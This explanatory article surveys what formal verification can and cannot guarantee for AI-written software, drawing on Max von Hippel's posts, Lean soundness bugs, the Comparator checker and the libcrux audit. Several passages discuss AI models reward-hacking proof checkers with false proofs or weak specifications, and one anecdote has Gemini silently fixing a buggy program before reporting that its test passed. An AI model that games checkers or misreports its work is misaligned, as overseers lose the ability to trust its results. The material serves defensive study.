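# Max von Hippel on what formal verification can and cannot guarantee for AI

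## What a machine-checked proof about software certifies

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property. A proof can cover every possible input, unlike testing, which runs the program on only some of them. For most of its history, the method was used mainly by academics and makers of critical systems, because people had to write the proofs by hand, which was slow. AI systems now write programs faster than anyone can read them. They have also become good at writing proofs, so researchers and investors have begun to ask whether the proofs could be used to verify the programs.

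Max von Hippel earned a doctorate at Northeastern University in 2025. His dissertation was on verifying network protocols (the rules computers use to exchange data) and automatically generating attacks against them. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Benchify, a startup in autoformalization, the use of AI to turn informal statements, proofs or code into a form that a machine can check. In 2026 he published several posts on the forum LessWrong, including *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, written in January with Quinn Dougherty.

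Von Hippel argues that machine-checked proofs are among the best tools available for auditing AI-written software. In his public letter *Proofs, Not Prayers*, he concedes that they solve only some of the safety problems AI poses, but he knows of nothing better for the ones they do solve. He and Dougherty warn that proofs can also mislead, because a proof is only as good as its assumptions, its checker and the statement it proves.

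### Program, specification, proof

In another post of 2026, von Hippel, Simon Henniger, Dougherty and Evan Miyazono put the aim into one line:

P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

Here P is a proof, S is a program, and φ (phi) is its specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. ⊢ means "proves" and ⊨ means "satisfies", so the line reads "P proves that S satisfies φ".

A theorem prover, such as Lean or ACL2, is software that mechanically checks proofs that people or AI systems write in it. In Lean, a core program called the kernel does the checking. The rest of Lean, including the notation and the commands that search for proofs, exists to produce a fully spelled-out proof for the kernel to check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, leaves the search commands off its list of things a user has to trust because, however complicated they are, they must produce a proof in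 the kernel's language.

Take a program that sorts lists of whole numbers. Given the empty list, it returns the empty list. Given a longer one, it sets the first element x aside, sorts the rest, and inserts x just before the first element at least as large as x, or at the end if there is none. Let φ be the property that the output is in order, meaning that for every input list L, each element of sort(L) is no larger than the element after it.

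The proof is by induction on the length of L. Inserting x into an ordered list keeps it in order, because everything ahead of x is smaller and everything behind it is at least as large. The program builds its output by such insertions, starting from the empty list, which is trivially in order, so every output is in order.

When the prover accepts this proof, it establishes that the sentence "for every list L, sort(L) is in order" follows, by the prover's rules, from its axioms and from the file's definitions of "sort" and "in order". This result covers infinitely many lists and holds no matter who wrote the proof. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, another LessWrong post, says the benefit is that verification narrows where bugs can occur, because the implementation now matches the specification and an attacker has to work on the gap between the specification and the world.

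But acceptance doesn't show that φ was the right thing to prove, and it applies to the sorting program as written inside the prover, which may differ from a Python version running on a server. Even for a program written in Lean, *Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes a theorem about the program, which requires trusting only the kernel, from a claim about the compiled program, which also requires trusting the compiler.

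### Axioms, and the case of choice

Every proof starts from axioms, statements the prover accepts without proof. Dougherty and von Hippel worry that an AI will pick axioms that make the proof easier but don't suit the user. Their example is the axiom of choice, which in Lean lets a proof take an element from any non-empty collection without a method for finding one. An AI asked to verify a program might use this axiom to simplify the proof, and report success when the prover accepts it. They write that the result could still be a "lie" for the user's purpose if the user needed the proof to generate an executable algorithm.

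The sorting program shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose P uses choice somewhere, perhaps through the rule that any statement is either true or false, which Lean derives from it. The program existed before the proof, and nobody runs P, so using choice changes neither the program nor the statement proved about it. The lists still come out in order. Using choice also could not have made the conclusion false here. Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that adding the axiom of choice to standard set theory proves nothing new about whole numbers, and statements about how a program behaves on finite lists of whole numbers can be expressed as statements about whole numbers. The most a user loses is information, because a proof that uses choice to show that a program halts may give no bound on how long it takes.

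If no program exists yet, one can instead prove that every list has an ordered rearrangement and then extract a sorting program from the proof. This works because a constructive proof contains a method for finding what it claims exists. A proof that uses choice may contain no such method, in which case there is no program to extract. So the example holds for extracted programs but doesn't apply to the more common task of auditing existing code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists choice among Lean's three standard axioms and calls them benign.

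An axiom added by hand is more serious. If the file assumes that sort(L) is always in order, P becomes one line long and worthless. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, and any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation. Unfinished proofs also appear in that list, because Lean treats a gap as an assumption.

### Declared trust

Some provers also let a user declare that a piece of code should be trusted. In ACL2, doing this makes the user, rather than the prover, responsible for soundness. Von Hippel and Dougherty note that the feature helps people connect verified ACL2 code to real systems written in Lisp, the language ACL2 is built on, but they also used it to present an ACL2 "proof" that 1 + 1 = 3.

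Dougherty and von Hippel anticipate the objection that any careful colleague would spot the declaration and read that part closely. They answer that the author may not be a colleague, and they assume an AI that tends to reward-hack, that is, to satisfy the letter of a scoring rule without doing the task. This describes the threat fairly, but a visible declaration is relatively easy to screen for, because a script can reject any file that contains one. The danger is mainly to users who don't know to look for one, and they themselves say that whoever builds the checking pipeline needs to be an expert.

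A Lean bug from September is a good illustration. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits described a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input. The mismatch yielded a contradiction, from which Fermat's Last Theorem followed in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The proof's list of axioms included an extra entry for the compiled code, so anyone who printed the list would have seen that the proof relied on more than the kernel. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

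### Soundness bugs

A soundness bug is a flaw in a theorem prover that lets it accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to let the prover prove any statement. Suppose it accepts both A and not-A. From A, it follows that "A or B" is true for any statement B. Since not-A rules out A, B follows. B could be "the output is sorted" for a program that returns its input unchanged.

Dougherty and von Hippel looked at Agda, a prover popular with type theorists, whose developers keep a public label for reported proofs of false. In January 2026 the label had 9 open and 74 closed reports. These counts show that such bugs are ordinary, but they aren't a failure rate and can't be used to rank provers, since a project whose developers look for bugs and file them openly will have a longer list. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post from July, notes soundness bugs in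 Isabelle and many other provers.

One commenter on the January post accepted the warning but disagreed about the cause. As far as the commenter knew, Lean's kernel had no known holes, and Lean was weak against hostile input because its developers hadn't put enough effort into hardening it, not because doing so was fundamentally difficult. To the commenter, hardening a theorem prover looked like the most promising way to build a checker that an AI in training could not cheat. Von Hippel agreed. The commenter later pointed to Comparator, a new Lean tool built for this situation.

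The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks for proofs, of which Comparator is the strictest. It distinguishes honest proof attempts from possibly malicious ones, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the possibly malicious ones.

| Check | What it catches | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Gaps in this theorem's own proof; honest bugs in proof-search code | The imported libraries and their axioms |
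| Printing the axioms | Gaps further down; axioms added by hand | Honest library authors |
| Replaying stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that slipped past the kernel | That no library code altered the meaning of the statement or the computer itself |
| Comparator | Code that does either of those things | Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, Comparator's own code, and the statement as a human wrote it |

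With Comparator, the user writes the theorem statement in a separate trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it as plain data, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves exactly the user's statement. These precautions matter because a Lean file can redefine its own notation and run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, so a theorem may not mean what it appears to say.

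### Lean's soundness in late 2026

The commenter's claim of "no known holes" stopped being true that summer. On July 22 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* says the bug did not affect Comparator. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that this "disproof" did get past Comparator.

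In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the failure to a missing check in how the kernel handles one class of data types. He calls it an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. That copy still had an unrelated bug, already reported and fixed in nanoda, and the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps if people keep both up to date, because the attack needed two distinct bugs.

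The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* records several further kernel repairs, including a fix for another soundness bug that affected people who used Comparator without a second kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes three more ways to prove false, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof in one of the three cases. Each needed a deliberately constructed input, so these bugs posed little risk to a mathematician checking her own work, but they are a concern for someone checking an untrusted AI's work.

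The repairs since then support the commenter's other claim, about effort. Comparator can now run nanoda alongside the official kernel, according to the tool's page, Lean's *Comparator*. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a built-in command that rechecks a whole project in a sandbox, with an option to use four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

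This reasoning is circular, since the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. A reader who distrusts that kernel has some reason to doubt the proof, especially as an AI wrote it. The circularity seems tolerable, because a bug would have to have corrupted that particular proof, and a sceptic can recheck it with nanoda. De Moura's own reservation is about the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation follows the original checking algorithm, so a compiler fault would have to occur twice to go unnoticed.

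Tools for testing Lean code exist, but people don't always run them. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a project that introduces mathematicians to Lean, reported in November that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated Lean code needs.

### A wager on the next false proof

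After the Collatz episode, von Hippel wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) with a Lean specialist at the Mathlib Initiative who appears as Thomas. The post describes a "formal methods summer" in which the field is attracting a lot of venture capital and several AI safety proposals now rely on provers. It also develops a worry that the January post only touched on. AI companies are likely to use Lean as a judge in reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for each proof that passes. If Lean accepts some invalid proofs, training will reward the models that find them, and a model that has learned to beat both the kernel and the company's monitors can probably fool people too.

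Von Hippel and his co-author have bet $256 on whether this will show in public. Von Hippel wins if, within a year of the post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, draws the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. He reasons that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that they will cheat in Lean too. From his experience in security, he also expects attacks from below the level anyone was watching, such as those that exploit the physics of memory chips.

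Thomas expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them. The disagreement is about whether those exploits can stay hidden. Lean is open to inspection, which makes it easy to attack but also lets an expert examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that passes one check tends to fail another. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz proof produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code. An exploit of the kernel must also pass through Comparator's exported file, which is inert data that experts can examine safely.

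Thomas seems to have the stronger case on kernel bugs. The post describes a verified kernel as something to hope for, and Lean's October release included one. But under the terms of the bet, a proof whose statement is subtly wrong also counts, and Thomas admits to having thought less about that possibility. Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't catch this kind of error. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In this version, the pair 3 and 3 counts as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof correctly passed all six kernel checks in Comparator's online version, because the statement as written is true.

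## Why writing the specification is the hardest part

A bad program specification, φ, is like the misleading Goldbach statement. In a March 2026 post, von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono argue that writing φ is the first and biggest obstacle to secure program synthesis. Secure program synthesis means automatically producing a program, a security specification for it and a proof that the program meets that specification. AI's skill at writing programs and proofs doesn't help if φ is wrong.

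The authors expect the specification, φ, to be too narrow or to assume too much. It is too narrow if, for example, whoever wrote it thought of SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into a form field, but forgot return-oriented programming, where an attacker strings together fragments of the program's own machine code. It assumes too much if it relies, say, on a chip always behaving in one known way.

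### Specifications that a useless program can meet

The specification φ for the sorting program required only that the output be in order. A program that returns the empty list for every input meets φ, because the empty list is in order, and a valid proof of this takes one line.

The fix is to also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for every list of whole numbers, but they still don't limit the running time. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ordered one meets both conditions, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements.

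Suppose φ covers only lists that are already in order. A program that returns its input unchanged would pass. AI systems make similar mistakes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an autoformalization model the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem covers no cases, and the false claim becomes provable.

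A bad definition can have the same effect. Dougherty and von Hippel warn in their January post that people very commonly make a theorem trivially true by misdefining a concept. In the sorting file, someone might define "in order" to mean that for any neighbours x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x. This is true of any two numbers, so every list counts as ordered and a program that does nothing passes again. Their own example is a proof that translating a program from Python to Lean preserves its behaviour. They consider the proof basically useless if it assumes that the program eventually halts.

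### The libcrux audit

The four authors' real-world example is libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen maintained at the time. The library's documentation, *libcrux*, says that some of its verified code comes from HACL*, an older verified library. The rest of the verified code is written in the language Rust, with proofs of runtime safety (the code does not fail while running) and functional correctness (its outputs match a mathematical specification). These proofs cover many core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards for exchanging keys and signing messages that should withstand quantum computers, but not the whole library.

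In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on different machines. The fault was in unverified backup code for processors that lack a certain instruction. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published an audit, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, which eventually listed five more flaws in libcrux and its sister library hpke-rs.

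| Where | Flaw | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| hpke-rs | No check for an all-zero shared secret, though the standard requires one | An attacker who supplies a bad public key can predict the encryption keys |
| hpke-rs | The message counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages | The library reuses values that must be unique, which can expose messages |
| libcrux, ECDSA signatures | The library accepts two forms of each signature | Someone without the private key can turn one valid signature into another |
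| libcrux, Ed25519 keys | The library alters the random seed before hashing it | The seed loses 5 of its 256 bits of randomness, which still leaves it safe from guessing |
| libcrux-psq | The program stops when decryption fails instead of returning an error | One malformed message crashes it |

None of these flaws was in verified code. In the last case, the verified decryption routine correctly returned an error, which an unverified wrapper then mishandled.

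A week later, Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He agreed that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs. In his experience, the bugs turn up in unverified parts, such as wrappers and platform-specific code, and not in the large verified parts. He admitted that in nine years of HACL* the developers had twice found errors in the specifications. But he wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

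Symbolic Software answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). Cryspen spun off CE Labs in June (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), and the audit pages now use the new company's name. The clearest of the three bugs is in the specification of the ML-KEM step that expands a compressed number. The step multiplies the number by 3329, divides by 2^d, where d is the number of bits it was compressed to, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding this way requires adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and belongs in the compression formula. With d = 1, it therefore expanded 0 to 832 when the answer should be 0.

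The Rust code had the right constant, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. The mismatch persisted from August 2024 because the build system accepted that proof without checking it. The specification is wrong, but Symbolic Software overstates one detail when it says the two formulas disagree on every input. At d = 11, one of the five settings it lists, they agree on more than two thirds of inputs, including zero.

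Another error in the specification was adding numbers in two incompatible representations. The third bug was a false lemma stating that any 12-bit number fits into a single bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, including this lemma's, while the project's status page listed the module as fully verified. Later that month, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) added a case of assuming too much, in which the proofs for some Intel processors relied on a false description of multiplication. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), last revised in June, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

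Symbolic Software is not neutral, since it fell out with Cryspen over the reports and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May. But it published the faulty lines, so anyone can check them, and Cryspen credited Kobeissi in its own advisory with reporting one of the flaws. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in the blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

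The four authors' summary of the case, that the verified properties were "pretty narrow" and the vulnerabilities unrelated to them, is only partly right. Functional correctness is a demanding property, and most of the flaws in the first audit were in code that had no proofs, so strengthening φ for the verified modules would not have caught them. The missing zero check fits the summary better, because a routine that computes the shared secret correctly does return zero for certain bad keys, and a proof of its correctness would succeed even without the check. The wrong constant is the best evidence for the authors' main argument, since an expert wrote φ for a published standard and still got it wrong.

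### Who decides what counts as secure

The authors call security a "social construct" and argue that mathematics cannot separate secure from insecure behaviour until someone says which of the program's functions the user wants. For example, website code that shows one customer's page to another works properly if the pages are public profiles, but the same code has a serious security hole if they are medical records.

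In the audited version of hpke-rs, test builds stopped when the message counter overflowed, but the builds people use carried on and reused old values. Stopping would have protected the messages there, whereas in libcrux-psq the vulnerability was that the program stopped.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) supports the authors' argument in a different way. Logic bugs occur when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and a tool cannot check software against a rule that nobody has written down.

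Some behaviours, however, are unwelcome in almost any program. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the startup Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on inputs under 64 MB. Someone still had to decide that crashes are bad, but could do so without asking each library's users what they wanted. So the authors are right in principle, but their point matters much more for access rules and payments than for memory errors.

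### Writing φ before the program

The authors add in a footnote that nobody can draft the specification φ independently of the program S, because φ describes S's observable behaviour. They conclude that promises to build a library of reusable safety properties are generally misleading, and that the program, the specification and the proof must be tackled together.

Taken literally, this is too strong. The φ for sorting refers only to the input and output lists. One could write it before any sorting program existed, and many different programs satisfy it. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, starts with Lean specifications of the algorithms. AI systems then write low-level code for each of six processor families and prove that every version computes the specified function, so one φ serves six programs. The benchmark *Clever* (2025) also separates the two tasks. For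 each of its 161 problems, an AI has to write a specification that matches a hidden reference, and then a program that provably meets the specification. Its designers took care to exclude specifications that give away the implementation.

Some specifications, such as the no-crash property, can also be reused across different programs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes "task-level specification generators", which produce the specifications for a whole class of tasks so that people don't have to write one for each.

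In all these examples, somebody had already settled what goes into the program and what comes out. Published standards do this for cryptography. Existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail, did it for the 123 libraries, because the tests' developers had already chosen which functions to call and how. So φ depends on the interface of S but not on its code. Choosing the interface is a large part of designing a new game or messaging app, and in those cases the authors are close to right. They say that φ is considerably harder to define for Flappy Bird or Zoom than for a trading system.

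### Whether secure software must be correct

The authors also reject the distinction between secure and correct software, which they call "inane". Attackers combine small unintended behaviours that each look harmless, so they argue that software has to be correct to be secure. Conversely, nobody would call a program with glaring security holes correct. Von Hippel wrote about this idea at length in his dissertation.

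Cryspen's security policy, in *libcrux 0.0.4*, comes close to this view. It treats any bug in a cryptographic library as a potential vulnerability, though not necessarily an actual one. The program that always returns an empty list is useless for sorting, but it leaks nothing about its input. Whether a bug helps an attacker depends on what the attacker wants and on the rest of the system. That is a good reason not to dismiss a bug as harmless, but it doesn't show that every bug is exploitable.

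Whether correct code is also secure depends on what "correct" includes. Bhargavan notes that compilers sometimes turn code designed to take the same time for every secret key into code whose running time varies. Someone who measures the time may then learn about the key even though every output is right. For this reason, Verified Garbage proves constant timing as well as correct output.

Defining "correct" as "does everything people want and nothing they don't" would preserve the equivalence, because a program that leaks its key would then be incorrect. But φ would have to contain all of that, which would make the hardest part of the job even harder. In practice, people prove selected security properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did so for the reference implementation of the messaging protocol Signal. The properties they proved include forward secrecy,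 which keeps past messages secret if a key leaks later. That result is valuable even if the rest of the library has bugs.

### What a well-aligned AI would still have to ask

The authors think AI could help write specifications, but that even an AI aligned with society's values would not answer every design question the way a particular user would like. They point out that otherwise, whenever an engineering manager and a product manager disagreed, one of them would have to be misaligned with society's values. But two decent people can disagree about whether deleting a message should also remove it from the recipient's phone.

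*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) similarly concludes that people should check the question and leave checking the answer to the verifier, because they may be unable to outsource deciding what they want. Still, the managers' disagreement shows only that shared values are not enough information. An AI can get more by asking, and the authors' remedies are mostly ways of doing this.

### Finding out what people want

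The authors call for tools for specification elicitation, which means finding out what people want from a program and stating it precisely. They see this mainly as a problem of designing good user interfaces. In March they knew of no autoformalization company working on it, though Mike Dodds of the company Galois was setting up a research organisation to do so.

One of their suggestions is that AI agents infer properties from existing code. If the code is wrong, an accurate description of it turns the bug into a requirement. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) tried something similar on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language. Their agents translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and 4,071 of the translated functions have passed review by a second agent.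 The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the program or corrupt memory. Describing code exactly is a good way to find odd behaviour, but calling that behaviour a bug requires a standard from outside the code, such as the manual or the general agreement that programs shouldn't crash.

Existing tests are a safer starting point, since developers wrote them to catch unwanted behaviour. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's project converted fuzz tests into specifications automatically, and that the AI then found hundreds of bugs the tests had missed. But these specifications are narrow, because a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing passes unless the test includes an assertion about the answer.

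Specifications that an AI writes also need review. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another study, AI-written program specifications accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

Another suggestion is to show people varied behaviours of a program and ask which are good, which are bad and why. Suppose one candidate program turns the list 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and another turns it into 1, 3, 3. A user can immediately say whether duplicates should stay, perhaps without having thought about it before. Answering these questions takes time, since a program with 30 independent two-way design choices needs at least 30 yes-or-no answers. People can also judge only the behaviours they see, so the specification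 φ won't cover an attack that never appears among the examples.

The most drastic option is to specify the program so fully that only one solution remains, which the computer scientist John Regehr calls "zero-degree of freedom". An untrusted AI would then only have to find that solution. This approach requires choosing what it means for two programs to be equivalent, then proving that any two programs satisfying φ are. The repaired φ for sorting determines every output, but both fast and extremely slow programs satisfy it. To exclude the slow ones, φ would also need to limit running time.

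With a full specification, people also have to read φ instead of the program. The authors accept the saying that a sufficiently detailed specification is code, and code can contain mistakes, such as the wrong constant in libcrux. The Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues take up about 6.5 million lines, which nobody has to read, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people do have to trust. Someone also has to keep a full specification up to date as the design changes, and von Hippel describes specifications as "living things" in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, another 2026 post.

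The four authors consider a compromise in which people fully specify the code that handles, say, credit cards, and leave the look of the interface to the AI. But they note that interface design can also cause security problems. If a payment screen hides the amount, a customer can be cheated even if the code behind it is flawless.

### A problem that moves

Scalable formal oversight is an umbrella term for using formal methods to check or restrict what AI systems produce and do. In his post on the subject, von Hippel says that specification is exceedingly difficult "even for experts", and that better tools for it are probably necessary before any of the field's other problems can be solved in practice.

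A commenter on *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* thought that better tools only relocate the problem. Formalization splits the question of whether a claim is true of the world into two: whether the claim follows from the specification, and whether the specification captures the world. A machine can check the first, but no proof can establish the second, because a proof starts from the specification. The commenter wanted research on specifications to concentrate on validation, which means checking that a program does the right thing, rather than on verification, which means checking that it meets its specification.

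Moving the problem can still make it smaller. Reading 26,000 lines is easier than reading millions, and some bad specifications are easy to expose. For sorting, one can test whether φ rejects a program that always returns the empty list or one that returns its input unchanged, and whether any list satisfies φ's assumptions. These checks would have caught the faulty sorting specifications above. But passing them doesn't prove that φ is what people wanted, so the commenter's central point stands. Von Hippel replied that he agreed with everything the commenter had said and offered to introduce them to "very well funded people" working on these problems.

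## From the formal model to the running program and the physical world

Even with the right specification φ and a prover free of soundness bugs, a proof covers only the formal model, which is the version of the program written inside the theorem prover. If a server runs a Python version of the sorting program, someone still has to show that it behaves like the Lean version. Dougherty and von Hippel call the possible difference between the two a semantic gap. They describe two ways to get existing code into a prover, translating it or rewriting it, and both can lead to a valid proof about a model that doesn't behave like the original code.

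### Translating a program

Translating Python into Lean requires a semantics, a precise account of what programs in a language do when they run. Someone writes down in the prover what each Python construct does, such as how an assignment changes a stored value and when a loop stops. A tool then translates the Python source into a Lean function that should do the same thing. To justify the tool, its developers might prove, for example, that for every program p and input x, if p halts on x with output y, then the translation of p also returns y on x.

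Dougherty and von Hippel consider such a proof basically useless because of the words "if p halts". A Python program might sort a list by going through it repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order, until a pass makes no swaps. If the programmer mistakenly makes it swap when the left number is greater than *or equal to* the right one, the program still sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly, but given 3, 3 it swaps the two threes forever. The theorem doesn't apply to that input, so the Lean translation may return anything, including the correct answer. Someone could then prove that the Lean version sorts every list, even though the Python version hangs on any list with a repeated number.

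Their verdict is too harsh for a sorting program, because any list the Python version returns will be in order, and one can prove separately that the program halts. But it is fair for software that should run indefinitely, such as a web server, because the theorem only covers programs that halt.

### Rewriting a program

The alternative is to rewrite the program in the prover's language, by hand or with AI. Changing the code along the way can make the proof easier. For example, it is often easy to reason about a list from one end in a prover and hard to do so from the other, so an expert chooses the easier direction. One user of Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, told Dougherty and von Hippel that it had spent more than 24 hours on an almost hopeless proof because it would not restructure what the user had written.

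An AI that restructures code can remove the bug it should have found. Dougherty and von Hippel gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately flawed sorting program and asked for a property-based test, which checks a general property on many generated inputs. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version, and reported that the test passed.

This is a single anecdote about an old model, and it involves a test rather than a proof. The problem is also easy to fix for tests, by having them load the original program from a file that the AI cannot change. There is no equivalent fix when an AI rewrites a program for a prover, because its task is to produce a new version.

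Sometimes a translation only needs to preserve part of the original program's behaviour. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, von Hippel lists as an open problem how to port code from languages like C to Lean or Rust while keeping only the "safe subset" of its behaviour. Somebody has to decide what belongs in that subset, so translation raises the same difficulty as writing φ. He also describes a benchmark of 54,000 property-based tests from GitHub, which his collaborators are turning into Lean theorems about "a lossy model of the code under test". A lossy model is good enough for measuring how well an AI proves theorems, but the proofs don't show that the original GitHub projects are correct.

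### Starting in Lean

A commenter on the January post thought it had missed the most obvious option, which is to write the software in Lean from the start. The commenter argued that only the Lean compiler could then introduce a gap, and that every other language has the same problem with its compiler. Von Hippel agreed that this would simplify things greatly if someone made it easy and fun for ordinary engineers. But he strongly expects people who program with AI to stay with Python and TypeScript for the foreseeable future, because beginners can review code in these languages more easily, AI models handle them well, and their libraries and tools are multiplying.

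His reply is about habits, which can change. AI models' limited knowledge of Lean is less of an obstacle now that Claude has written the con-leche kernel and its proof. Libraries are harder to replace, since a Lean program that charges a credit card still has to call software outside Lean. Lean also doesn't eliminate the gap between logic and compiled code, as September's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed.

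### GossipSub

In his own research, von Hippel has tried to narrow the gap with tests. The blockchains Ethereum and Filecoin use GossipSub, a protocol that lets computers, called peers, pass messages to one another without a central server. To save bandwidth, each peer sends full messages to only some of its neighbours, which makes it easier for a malicious peer to disrupt the network by not passing messages on. As a defence, each peer keeps a score for every neighbour and stops exchanging full messages with any whose score falls below zero.

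Messages belong to topics. In each topic, a neighbour gains points for staying connected and delivering messages promptly, and loses points for delivering too few messages or invalid ones. Its overall score is a weighted sum of its topic scores, up to an optional cap, plus a few general bonuses and penalties. Each application chooses its own weights and cap.

GossipSub's developers described it in English and implemented it in Go. Every attack failed in earlier emulations with 1,000 honest and 4,000 malicious peers, but these runs used only one topic. In *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers* (2022), Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues built a formal model of GossipSub in ACL2s, an extension of ACL2 that also searches for counterexamples.

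Their model is a 6,768-line program that can simulate networks of any size. It covers everything in the English description, including what each peer stores and how it responds to each event, but it simplifies the surroundings. A message is just a pair of numbers, messages can arrive out of order but are never lost or corrupted, and the peers have already found one another.

The researchers tied the model to the Go code in three ways:

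- They rewrote all the Go code's tests as tests or theorems about the model.
- They made the Go code print records of its runs, and checked that the records had the data types the model expects.
- They turned counterexamples from the model into tests of the Go code, which passed, meaning that the code behaved as the model predicted.

This work exposed differences between the English description and the code. For instance, the code periodically updates the penalty for delivering too few messages, whereas the description calls for an update only when a peer drops a neighbour. The model mostly follows the description, but it allows some weights to be zero where the description required them to be negative, because Filecoin uses zero weights to switch off parts of the score. According to the companion paper, *Verification of GossipSub in ACL2s* (Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023), the developers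 then agreed to allow zero.

The researchers wrote four properties that the score should have, since GossipSub came with none.

| Property | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Neighbours with identical records get identical scores | True for every configuration |
| Better behaviour never lowers the score of an established neighbour | True for every configuration |
| Worse behaviour lowers the score | False for Ethereum, true for Filecoin |
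| A neighbour that keeps failing in one topic eventually loses its positive overall score | False for Ethereum, true for Filecoin |

The last property fails for Ethereum because good behaviour in some topics can make up for sabotage in others. In one counterexample, a peer delivers almost nothing in two of five topics and scores −4.5 and −25 in them. It scores 22.21, 7.80 and 7.78 in the other three. The five scores add up to 8.29, so its neighbours keep it. The third property fails because of the cap on the sum of topic scores. In another counterexample, a peer's sum falls from 59.42 to 43.42, but both values are above the cap, so its overall score doesn't change.

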